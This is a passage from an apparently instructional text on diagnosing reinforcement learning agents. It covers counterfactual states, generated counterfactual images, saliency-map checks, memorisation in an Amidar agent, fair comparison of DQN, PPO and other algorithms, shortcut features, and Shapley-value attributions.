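where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling a small dose of insulin therefore counts about as much as doubling a large one. In their example of a diabetes patient, an alternative series of doses raises the reward over an hour from 12.8 to 13.7, with $D = 1.13$.

An alternative sequence may earn more just by luck, though. If the environment is random, even the original policy will sometimes do better on a second attempt from the same state. A developer should compare averages over many runs, or use the same random numbers for both branches.

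Research on alternative sequences is still sparse. Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one.

### Searching for the smallest change with STACHE

In the treasure example, the developer chose the change by hand, using a list of suspected causes. When the developer doesn't suspect any causes yet, a program can search for the smallest change that alters the action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this search exactly for small tasks in which a short list of discrete variables, called factors, describes every state.

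In one of their tasks, a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks in a 5 × 5 grid and drops them at another. The factors are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and the destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical factors, plus 1 for each non-numerical factor that differs. Moving the taxi three cells is a distance of 3, while moving the passenger between any two landmarks is a distance of 1.

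The search treats the policy as a black box and needs only its action in each state:

1. Start from the state in question and note the agent's action.
2. Check the agent's action in every state at a distance of 1.
3. Where the action is the same, add that state to the region and check its neighbours too. Where the action differs, record the state as part of the boundary and go no further in that direction.
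4. Stop when there are no new neighbours to check.

The result is a connected region in which the agent always takes the same action. Elashkin and Grumberg call this the robustness region. The boundary states nearest to the starting point are the minimal counterfactuals. The search finds all of them, because every earlier state on a shortest path to one is closer to the start, so the agent must take the original action there. A faster version finds the minimal counterfactuals without mapping the rest of the region.

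Elashkin and Grumberg applied the search to a DQN taxi agent before, halfway through and at the end of training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's landmark and should pick the passenger up. In the other, it has to drive south to reach the passenger:

| Training completed | Action at the landmark | Region size | Action when driving | Region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | North, into a wall | 9 | Not reported | Not reported |
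| 50% | Pick up | 3 | North (wrong) | 1 |
| 100% | Pick up | 3 | South (right) | 125 |

The region around the pick-up shrank as the agent learned, which makes sense because a pick-up works only where the passenger is. The three states left in it differ only in the destination. The region for driving south grew to a quarter of the task's 500 states. Halfway through training, when the agent wrongly drove north, any change of 1 to the state altered its action.

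The size of a region means little until the developer knows how large it should be. Elashkin and Grumberg also examined a PPO agent in an empty room, and found one state where its decision to move forward had a region of 16 states and another where the region had only two. They call the second decision brittle. It may be, but an agent that crosses a room diagonally has to turn somewhere, and the region will be small wherever it turns. The developer should check whether the actions in neighbouring states are wrong, not just different.

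In the treasure grid, the short-sighted agent would change its action if the distances to the two treasures changed by a total of 2. The clipped agent would value the treasures equally after a total change of 3 and choose the large one after a change of 4. The distance to the nearest counterfactual therefore also distinguishes the two faults.

The method has fairly strict limits. It assumes that the policy always takes the same action in a given state. The factors must be discrete, because continuous ones have no smallest step. A developer could round a robot's joint angles to a grid, but the spacing would then affect which change was smallest. The number of states also grows quickly with distance. With ten numerical factors, 20 states are at a distance of 1 and about 28,000 are at a distance of 5. The developer also chooses the factors, and different choices can give different explanations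 of the same action.

### Generating counterfactual images

An Atari agent receives an image rather than a short list of factors, so researchers trained neural networks to generate the changed state. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), an early version of the work by Olson and colleagues, introduced this approach.

In their method, an encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers. During training, a second network is trained to predict the agent's action from these numbers, and the encoder learns to leave out information that would help it do so. A generator then redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the numbers contain little about the action, the generator learns to use the probabilities to draw the parts of the picture related to it. When given different probabilities, it may move the player's ship or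 remove an enemy. To keep the new probabilities realistic, the program takes the agent's internal representation of the frame and finds the nearest point where the agent would prefer the other action.

Olson and colleagues tested whether these images help people find a fault. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, one normally and one with the player's ship hidden from its input. The two scored almost the same, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

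Thirty people who were not machine learning experts played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction. They also chose which of four things it was blind to: aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. They then studied ten explanations per agent, each with the original frame, the counterfactual frame, and a version with the differences highlighted. For each explanation, they marked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a summary of their responses, they answered the original questions again.

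Another 30 people did the same with real frames instead of generated ones. For each original frame, a program searched 25 million recorded frames for the one most similar in the agent's internal representation but that led to a different action.

| | Found the flawed agent, before | After | Named the flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

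Nobody in the group with generated frames had named the flaw after watching only the videos. Many participants noticed that the ship never moved in the generated frames for the flawed agent. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, for example with extra aliens on the far side of the screen, and people found them confusing.

This is good evidence that counterfactual images can expose an input that an agent ignores, but the task was easier than real debugging. The participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty and were given four possible diagnoses, including the correct one. Olson and colleagues also used a different generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its images more visible, which may have given participants an unintended clue.

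Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later fed such images back to the agents. For the two Space Invaders agents, only 17% and 18% of the images made by the earlier method led to the intended action. So the participants probably found the fault using images that were mostly not true counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that such images can still expose a hidden ship as long as the ship stays put while other things change.

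One method is based on programs that turn photographs of horses into zebras. Its developers sort frames by the agent's action and train a network to convert a frame from one group into another while changing as little as possible. The method needs only frames and actions, not access to the agent's internals. In their test of five agents, 46% to 70% of its images led the agent to choose the intended action, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but in the test they received four copies of one image and couldn't see any movement, which may explain some of the failures with both methods.

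Huber and colleagues give an example of using a counterfactual to distinguish between two possible causes of an action. A Pac-Man agent takes a detour on its way to a pill, either because a ghost is nearby or because it hasn't learned the shortest path. In the generated counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the direct path, so the ghost is the likelier cause.

In the user study, people tried to identify which objects mattered most to three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. They scored an average of 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the earlier method's images and 1.65 with the new method's. The images didn't help people choose the right agent for a goal, such as surviving longer, or make them more satisfied with the explanations. In practice, developers should feed every generated image back to the agent and discard those that don't produce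 the stated action.

### When a small change misleads

A change that alters the agent's action may still produce an impossible state. In Seaquest, a game where the player controls one submarine, Olson and colleagues' generator once drew two player submarines. The agent's action in such a state is weak evidence of how it plays the game.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured how often this happens in a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where a PPO agent moves bikes between five stations. They compared a version of GANterfactual-RL for numerical inputs with three variants of RACCER, a method that searches for counterfactuals among states the simulator can actually reach. A counterfactual counted as plausible if it met three constraints, such as no station holding more bikes than its capacity:

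| Method | Preparation | Time per counterfactual | Plausible | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

RACCER-Advance looks for changes that could happen in the future, while RACCER-Rewind changes the agent's past actions. For debugging, a search that takes a few minutes but returns only possible states is usually the better choice, though it restricts the questions a developer can ask. In the treasure grid, it could never move a treasure, but it could move the agent one step towards the large treasure, which distinguishes the same two faults.

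Plausible counterfactuals can still be hard to interpret. The bike-sharing agent has 38 inputs, and even the method that changed the fewest inputs changed about 12 on average, so the developer can't tell which changes mattered. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action, so a state in which the agent moves eight bikes instead of seven would count as a counterfactual.

Another problem is that several changes may be equally small. For the trained taxi agent at the landmark, nine states are at a distance of 1, and only two of them are in the region. The other seven are all minimal counterfactuals. One of these differs only in the destination. It is presumably the state in which the passenger is already at the destination, so the episode is over and the agent never has to act. A developer who saw only this counterfactual might conclude that the agent wrongly uses the destination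 to decide whether to pick up the passenger.

The short-sighted treasure agent has three minimal counterfactuals: moving the large treasure two steps closer, moving the small one two steps further away, or moving each by one step. A developer who saw only the second might conclude that the large treasure's position doesn't matter. Together, the three show that the agent switches to the large treasure when it is only one step further away than the small one. All four methods in the bike-sharing comparison returned one counterfactual per state, so a developer should look for others before drawing conclusions.

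Finally, the change may not match the concept the developer wants to test. Atrey and colleagues call an edit a distortion if it alters pixels without altering the state of the game, such as blurring a patch of the screen. The agent may respond quite differently to a blurred enemy than to no enemy. Changing the game's state directly avoids this problem but can alter too much, which they call a fat-hand intervention. For example, teleporting the player to test the effect of its position also changes its distance from every enemy. To test a specific claim, they recommend changes that keep the relevant concept intact, such as reflecting a scene along a line of symmetry.

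### Testing claims from saliency maps

Many saliency maps are made by distorting the agent's input, so Atrey and colleagues tested whether claims based on these maps still held when the game itself changed. They used A2C agents and versions of two Atari games in which the researchers could move any object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers, and people often say that agents learn to aim for such gaps. The saliency map seemed to support this because it highlighted the area around the gap. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, they found that the saliency depended on the gap's position as well as its presence. The gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

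In Amidar, enemies near the player appeared more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close ones. Across 1,000 frames, however, there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

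With the earlier finding about Amidar's score display, this makes three claims that looked convincing on a saliency map but did not hold up. Three is a small number, and Atrey and colleagues picked the claims themselves. In the tests with bricks and enemies, they also measured the effect on saliency, not on the agent's actions, so the Breakout agent might still aim for gaps even though the map is poor evidence for it. A more direct test would move the gap and count how often the agent sends the ball through it.

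### Asking questions in plain language

Running these queries by hand takes some programming, and several tools now let people ask questions about the agent through an interface instead. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an early example, which lets users ask why an agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it generally takes a given action. The answers come from a decision tree fitted to the policy, so they can be wrong where the tree approximates the policy poorly.

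Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use large language models to interpret typed questions and choose a suitable method. For questions about which inputs mattered, the system runs a version of SHAP. For questions about what the agent expected to gain, it simulates the future and splits the reward into its parts. For "what if" questions, it simulates a counterfactual outcome, which can involve more than a single action:

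- The user can fix an action for a period, such as holding a pump at 2.5 volts.
- The user can ask for a different style of behaviour, such as a more conservative one. The system then moves each action only part of the way towards the agent's original choice. At a setting of 0.3, a jump from 2 to 6 volts becomes a step from 2 to 3.2.
- The user can propose another policy, such as a simple on-off switch. A language model writes the code for it, while others check the code and suggest corrections.

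Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls the water levels in a set of connected tanks. When the target for one tank changed, its water level first moved the wrong way, which looks like a mistake. They asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The opposite action fixed the problem in that tank but worsened a similar one in another, and overall control suffered. The agent's behaviour was apparently a sensible compromise, so a developer who trained it away would have made the agent worse.

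With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right type of explanation for 96.6% of 90 test questions, or 97.5% when its instructions included a few examples. These scores don't measure the quality of the written explanations, which Kim and colleagues judged themselves on a handful of cases. They did not test whether the system helps developers find faults. A developer who uses it should check each written explanation against the simulated trajectories that come with it.

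## Comparing agents trained with different algorithms

Counterfactual queries are useful only if the agent reacts to changes consistently. One research team spent a long time trying to explain an agent that didn't, and then asked whether its training algorithm caused the inconsistency.

### The Amidar agent

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained with DQN to play Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player scores by covering the line segments of a grid while five enemies patrol it. The researchers, who were part of an explainability programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, chose the game after a week of playing video games from that decade. They trained the agent until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. It seemed to play cleverly. For example, it would head towards an enemy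 and turn into a side path at the last moment.

The team wanted explanations such as "the agent went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have carried on". Their program couldn't produce any that made sense, because the agent's reactions to the altered situations followed no pattern. They debugged the program at length before they began to suspect the agent.

Druce and colleagues then changed the game by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply each time. They compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in any other scene.

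*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that filling in a single line segment before the game started cut the agent's reward about tenfold, even though it left the agent slightly less to do. When the researchers filled in up to four segments or started the player in a random place, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. The agent's value estimates would not have revealed the problem, because they were roughly right on the normal board but too high on the altered ones.

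The altered boards might have been harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on them. These agents scored 77% of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with random starting places, so both changes left the game quite playable. But an agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, so a low score under that change is weak evidence of memorisation.

"Memorised" may also be slightly too strong a word. The agent survived longer in positions it could have met in training, such as after ten or twenty random moves, than on boards it could never have seen. An agent replaying a fixed list of moves would probably have failed in both cases.

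The agent had little need to learn anything more general during training, because every game started from the same position and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random moves, the DQN agent earned nearly twice as much reward on all the altered boards. Training for longer made generalisation slightly worse.

### Ruling out a broken explainer

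The incoherent explanations therefore described the agent correctly, but a bug in the explanation program could have produced the same output. A developer needs to know whether the agent or the program is the cause.

A quick check is to save a state, reload it unchanged and see whether the agent repeats its action. If it doesn't, and the policy isn't random, the program is probably corrupting the state. The developer can also run the explainer on a simple hand-written agent, such as one that turns back whenever an enemy is within three squares. If the explainer can't recover this rule, it isn't ready to be used on a neural network. The hand-written agent should receive its inputs in the same form as the trained one, or the test will miss errors in converting them.

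If the explainer passes, the developer can measure the agent's return in altered environments, as the Amidar team did, ideally with a second agent trained in each environment for comparison. The most convincing test is to retrain the agent on more varied situations. If the same explainer then gives sensible explanations, the original agent was the problem. Sensible explanations may still be uninteresting, since an agent that always takes the same action has no counterfactual states to find.

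A saliency map is a poor substitute for these checks. In the dissertation *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022), one of the Amidar researchers, treats the high saliency of the displayed score as a clear sign of memorisation. But in tests by Atrey and colleagues, saliency was a bad predictor of the effect of changing that score, so the altered boards are much better evidence.

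### Was DQN to blame?

The team compared DQN with PPO in seven environments and also tried MuZero, which learns to predict what will happen and plans ahead. All the algorithms did well in the environment they had trained in and badly in ones that differed even subtly.

The agents differed in how well they handled situations they had not seen in training. CoinRun is a platform game that can generate many different levels. After training on 10,000 levels, PPO could handle 90% of new ones and DQN 80%. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the tests used a much wider range of starting positions than training did. PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%, with MuZero in between. Over 50 steps or fewer, MuZero did best. It was set to predict 50 steps ahead because longer predictions required too much computation, which also kept the team from running it on more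 complex tasks.

DQN thus failed about twice as often as PPO in both tasks. That fits the Amidar results, but it doesn't show that DQN caused the memorisation, since random opening moves helped a DQN agent so much. Druce and colleagues' brief account also omits the settings and the spread between runs, so it's hard to know how much of a ten-point gap is due to the algorithm.

### What counts as the same algorithm

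*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares algorithms to species of rat. A single trained agent is like one rat, PPO with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies, and PPO with its settings left open is like the whole species. Comparing one DQN agent with one PPO agent is therefore like comparing one rat from each of two species.

Anything that isn't part of either algorithm should be the same for both agents, including the inputs, the network, the discount factor, the processing of rewards and the limit on episode length. Both agents should also train for the same number of steps, not the same number of episodes. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. After one episode each, the first agent has had about a hundred times as much experience.

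Some settings can't sensibly be the same for every algorithm, since a learning rate that suits DQN may not suit PPO. The developer should put the same effort into tuning each algorithm and check that the best value isn't at the edge of the range they tried. They should then train new agents with the chosen settings, because the best tuning runs may have done well by chance.

A developer comparing two algorithms with a standard t-test at the 5% level needs about 6 seeds per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two standard deviations between their average results. This rises to about 17 seeds for a difference of one standard deviation and 64 for half of one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares how often several tests miss real differences or report false ones, and provides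 code.

Three training runs per algorithm are rarely enough to show that two algorithms produce different agents. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every PPO agent scores higher than every DQN agent, a two-sided permutation test gives $p = 2/20 = 0.1$. With four runs each, $p$ can be as low as $2/70 \approx 0.03$. Explaining more states doesn't help, because ten thousand attributions from one PPO agent describe that agent precisely but don't measure how much PPO agents vary.

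### Choosing the states

A good way to compare two agents is to look at states in which they would act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, find these states by running one agent and checking at every step what the other would have done. They then swap the roles, because each agent visits states that the other may never reach. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also runs both policies for a fixed number of steps from each disagreement, so that the developer can compare where they end up and ignore disagreements that make no difference.

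Disagreement between agents trained with different algorithms should be compared with disagreement between agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds. Suppose DQN and PPO agents disagree in 20% of the states, on average. If two DQN agents disagree in 18%, and so do two PPO agents, the choice of algorithm explains very little of the disagreement. If agents trained with the same algorithm disagree in only 5%, the choice of algorithm probably explains most of it.

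Lee's dissertation offers a way to find the disagreement that matters most. If $K(s)$ is the expected number of times the agent enters state $s$, with later visits discounted, the value of the starting state is

$$V(s_0) = \sum_s R(s)\,K(s)$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for entering $s$. Lee splits the visits into those before and those after the agent reaches some chosen state, and calculates how much the total would change if a different policy took over there. A state the agent seldom reaches will therefore count for little, however badly the policies disagree in it. The calculation runs through every state, so it suits only small tasks, and Lee demonstrates it on a grid and on blackjack.

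### Attention trajectories

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made one of the more careful comparisons of what agents learn to use under different algorithms. They trained agents to play Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns instead of just the average. They used ten seeds for each algorithm on each game and the same network architecture for all agents.

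"Attention" here means how much of the network's output a saliency method traces back to each object on the screen. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. Beylier and colleagues keep the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output, trace each one back to the pixels, and add up the pixels belonging to each object. For an object $o$ and a set of images $X$, the attention is

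$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k} R_k(x)\sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $R_k$ is neuron $k$'s share of the output and $R_p^{(k)}$ is pixel $p$'s share of that neuron. They repeat this throughout training on the same 50 images, so any change must come from the network.

In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms first shifted their attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores rose noticeably. DQN and QR-DQN agents later turned back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Differences in score don't explain this, because QR-DQN scored about 400, like A2C and PPO, while DQN stayed near 200.

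Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. As a control, recolouring the score display and a wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This makes it unlikely that just any change of colour disrupts the DQN agents.

To separate differences between algorithms from differences between seeds, they measured the distance between the final attention profiles of every pair of agents and ranked the distances. With $n$ agents, the test statistic is

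$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}} - \bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rank for pairs trained with different algorithms or with the same one. It is 1 if agents of the same kind are always more alike than agents of different kinds, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. It came to 0.80 in Pong and between 0.88 and 0.93 in the other games.

The four groups clearly differ, but Beylier and colleagues count an algorithm's settings as part of the algorithm, and the size of DQN's memory of past experience matters a great deal. With memories of 100,000 steps or more, DQN agents gave the bricks up to about 60% of their attention. With much smaller memories, the figure was closer to 25%, near that of A2C and PPO, and the agents scored similarly but coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents per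 memory size. Still, a developer whose DQN agent fails when the bricks change colour should probably try a smaller memory before switching to PPO.

Nor does a distinctive profile point to the algorithm as its cause. A2C agents trained on two versions of Pong with different rewards were even easier to tell apart, with $R = 0.97$. (The rewards may not be the whole reason, as one of the two balls also bounced differently.)

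### Boosted trees in place of a neural network

*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025) keeps PPO but replaces the neural network with gradient-boosted trees, so the policy is the sum of many small decision trees. After collecting experience, the algorithm computes how the action probabilities and value estimates should change, fits a new tree to that change, and adds it to the sum. The resulting policy is far too large to read the way one can read a surrogate tree.

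In one test, the agent had to pick up a particular ball in a room with three balls. A red box was next to the right ball, next to a wrong one, or absent. Across five seeds, the boosted trees did better than neural networks in all three arrangements.

Fuhrer and colleagues used SHAP to see what contributed to the decision to pick up the ball. For the trees, the target ball counted most strongly in favour, followed by the instruction naming it, and the other objects counted against. For the neural network, the cells around the target mattered most, and the instruction counted against picking it up. They conclude that the network relied on misleading surroundings.

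The scores support this conclusion better than the attributions do. The published SHAP values describe only the final action of one successful run, in which both agents picked up the right ball. Networks that behave identically can still have different attributions. The box also seems to have counted against picking up the ball, which is odd if the network had learned to treat it as a sign of the target. Attributions from several seeds, in rooms where the network chose the wrong ball, would be more useful.

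Both agents learned by PPO, so this experiment tests only the effect of the function approximator, the part that turns an observation into action probabilities and value estimates. A developer who compared boosted trees trained by PPO with a neural network trained by DQN couldn't tell whether the learning rule or the function approximator mattered. The trees' advantage also depends on the inputs. Neural networks did better on most Atari games played from the console's raw memory.

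### When the code matters more than the algorithm

Even with the network, inputs and discount factor held fixed, one algorithm's code may contain improvements that the other's lacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined this for PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which limits each policy update with an explicit constraint instead of clipping. They found nine such details in a standard PPO program, including scaled and clipped rewards, normalised observations and a particular way of setting the starting weights. They then trained both algorithms with and without a set of these details on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, using at least 80 agents for each average:

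| Task | PPO, with details | TRPO, with details | PPO, without | TRPO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 1,030 | 674 | 586 |

The usual comparison is PPO with the details against TRPO without them, which makes PPO appear 501 points better on Walker2d. But PPO leads by only 242 points when both have the details and trails by 56 when neither does, for an average lead of 93. The details add 557 points to PPO's score and 259 to TRPO's, or 408 on average. On Humanoid, TRPO scores higher than PPO when both have the details and lower when neither does, so which algorithm is better depends on the task and on whether the details are included.

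Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of implementation details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set, which may have favored TRPO. However, they also trained PPO without clipping, its supposedly defining feature. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than ordinary PPO, but scored lower on the other two tasks.

Different implementations of PPO can differ just as much. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular implementations on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five seeds per game. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

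Even the three good versions differed significantly in nine games. About three games would do so by chance at the 5% level, but some of the gaps were very large. In Atlantis, one version averaged 2.1 million points and the others less than 1 million. The gap came from that version's environment, which allowed longer episodes, and not from PPO. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit for all three, its average dropped to about 850,000. This change removed the significant differences in three of the nine games.

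Treating implementation details such as reward scaling as part of PPO doesn't work for diagnosis. A developer who blames PPO for a fault that comes from reward scaling will replace the whole algorithm and may carry the fault over to the next one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does treat these details as part of PPO, which is reasonable for a developer who only wants to choose a library and can compare the programs as they come.

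To find the cause, the developer can copy Engstrom and colleagues' design but measure the behaviour or explanation in question instead of the return. Suppose a DQN agent in the treasure grid takes the small treasure and a PPO agent takes the large one. The difference could come from reward clipping rather than from DQN being short-sighted. The DQN code may clip rewards at 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, while the PPO code clips them at 10, which leaves the large treasure's reward intact. The developer should train both algorithms with both limits, using several seeds for each of the four combinations, and count how many agents go to the large treasure. If the choice of treasure depends on the limit and not on the algorithm, clipping explains the original difference.

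Some details of one algorithm have no counterpart in the other. PPO, for instance, has no long-term memory of past experience. The developer can then vary the detail in the algorithm that has it, as Beylier and colleagues did with DQN, and see whether the difference between the two algorithms disappears.

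## Checking how an agent uses hand-crafted features

If an agent's inputs are the problem, changing the algorithm won't help. Each hand-crafted feature reflects the developer's decision about what information the agent receives and in what form. A developer who adds a feature needs to check whether the agent uses it and whether using it helps.

### What a feature can do to an agent

A feature may give the agent information it needs, such as which side of the corridor the chest is on. It may also duplicate another input, for example when the agent receives the same distance in both steps and metres.

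Some features are shortcuts, meaning they correlate with the right action during training without being a reason for it. Others impose the developer's strategy. Suppose the treasure agent receives only the direction of the nearest treasure. If the treasures' positions vary, it can't locate the large one, so it will probably learn to take whichever is nearer, whatever its discount factor.

| Effect of the feature | In a tree | In a rule set | In an attribution plot |
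|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies needed information | Tested near the top, whatever the seed | Appears in many accurate rules | High where the information matters |
| Duplicates another input | One copy appears, and which one varies between fits | Copies replace each other in similar rules | Copies share the credit |
| Offers a shortcut | Tested where another input should be | Conditions mention the wrong object | High for something that shouldn't matter |
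| Imposes a strategy | Small tree that mostly tests this feature | A few short rules that restate the feature | Nearly all the credit goes to it |

An agent may depend heavily on a hand-crafted feature because the feature provides information it needs or because the feature imposes a strategy. To find out which, the developer can train another agent on the raw values used to compute the feature, such as the distance and size of every treasure, and see whether it behaves differently.

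In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut in Pong. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Agents trained on pixels scored well and their saliency maps looked sensible, but they couldn't catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. The researchers also trained agents on named objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the paddles, and copied the policies into decision trees. The trees showed that the agents relied on the opponent. Removing the relations that involved the opponent and retraining corrected this, but it also restricts the agent, which might otherwise have learned to aim away from the opponent's paddle.

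The problem also occurs with clean inputs. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same flaw in networks that received six numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. Some of these networks had a perfect average score.

A tree may omit a feature that seems essential because the agent can earn reward without it. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up to save a joey. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* found that the most important features were unrelated to this goal. The agent was fighting monkeys, which also earns points, so a better feature for the joey's position probably wouldn't have helped.

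### Shapley values for a two-feature policy

Inputs often act together, so an attribution method needs a rule for sharing the credit. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. They treat the features as players who join a team one at a time, and give each feature the average change it makes over every possible order of joining. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the quantity to explain when only the features in $C$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

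$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that follows road signs. Each sign gives a direction and a distance: "right, 10 miles" at the first junction and "left, 2 miles" at the second. To explain the right turn at the first junction, let $v$ be the probability of turning right. When the direction and distance are both known, $v$ is 1. When neither is known, $v$ is 0.5, because the car turns right at half of its junctions.

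Suppose the direction alone is enough to make the car turn right, while the distance alone leaves the probability at 0.5. Then

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5$$
$$\phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

If the distance alone is also enough, each feature gets $\tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$.

Both results can describe the same car, because they depend on how the calculation fills in an unknown feature. The marginal approach, which SHAP uses, draws the missing direction from all the car's records, so half the time it combines 10 miles with a left arrow, which never occurs on the road. The conditional approach uses only records that match the known distance. Because 10 miles always comes with a right arrow, the distance reveals the direction and gets half the credit, even if the car's network ignores the distance.

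Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach, because the alternative can evaluate the policy on impossible states, where its response is hard to interpret. But a developer who wants to know whether the network uses a particular input should apply both approaches, because a feature that gets credit only under the conditional approach may just be correlated with one the network uses.

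Duplicate features can change an importance ranking. Suppose an agent's speed contributes 0.3 to the probability of braking and the distance to an obstacle contributes 0.2, independently of each other. If the developer adds a second copy of the speed, the conditional approach gives each copy 0.15, so distance ranks first. A developer who then removed the two lowest-ranked inputs would lose the most important information. Treating the two copies as a single player restores the 0.3. Under the marginal approach, the split depends on how much the network uses each copy.

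Averaging a feature's contributions across states can hide its influence altogether. At the second junction, the direction contributes −0.25 to the probability of turning right, which cancels the 0.25 from the first junction. Beechey and colleagues prove that with the conditional approach, every feature's average contribution to an action's probability is zero over the states the agent visits. A ranking of features should therefore average the absolute values of the contributions.

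The calculation needs a value for every subset of features, and Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit for exact results at around 20 features, or about a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the values instead. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features, the mean squared error of the estimates fell below 0.01. The paper also tests the method with 36 features, which is too many to compute exact values and check the estimates against them.

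Another experiment updated the explanation while the agent was still learning. The explanation's error jumped when the agent improved quickly, unless the explanation received at least ten updates for each policy update. So if an attribution suddenly changes during training, the explanation may be lagging behind the agent.

### Actions, returns and value predictions

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things a developer might want to explain: the action the agent takes, the return it gets, and an estimate of that return. A feature can matter for one and not for the others. With the conditional approach, the direction on the road sign gets these Shapley values:

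| | Action taken | Return | Value prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

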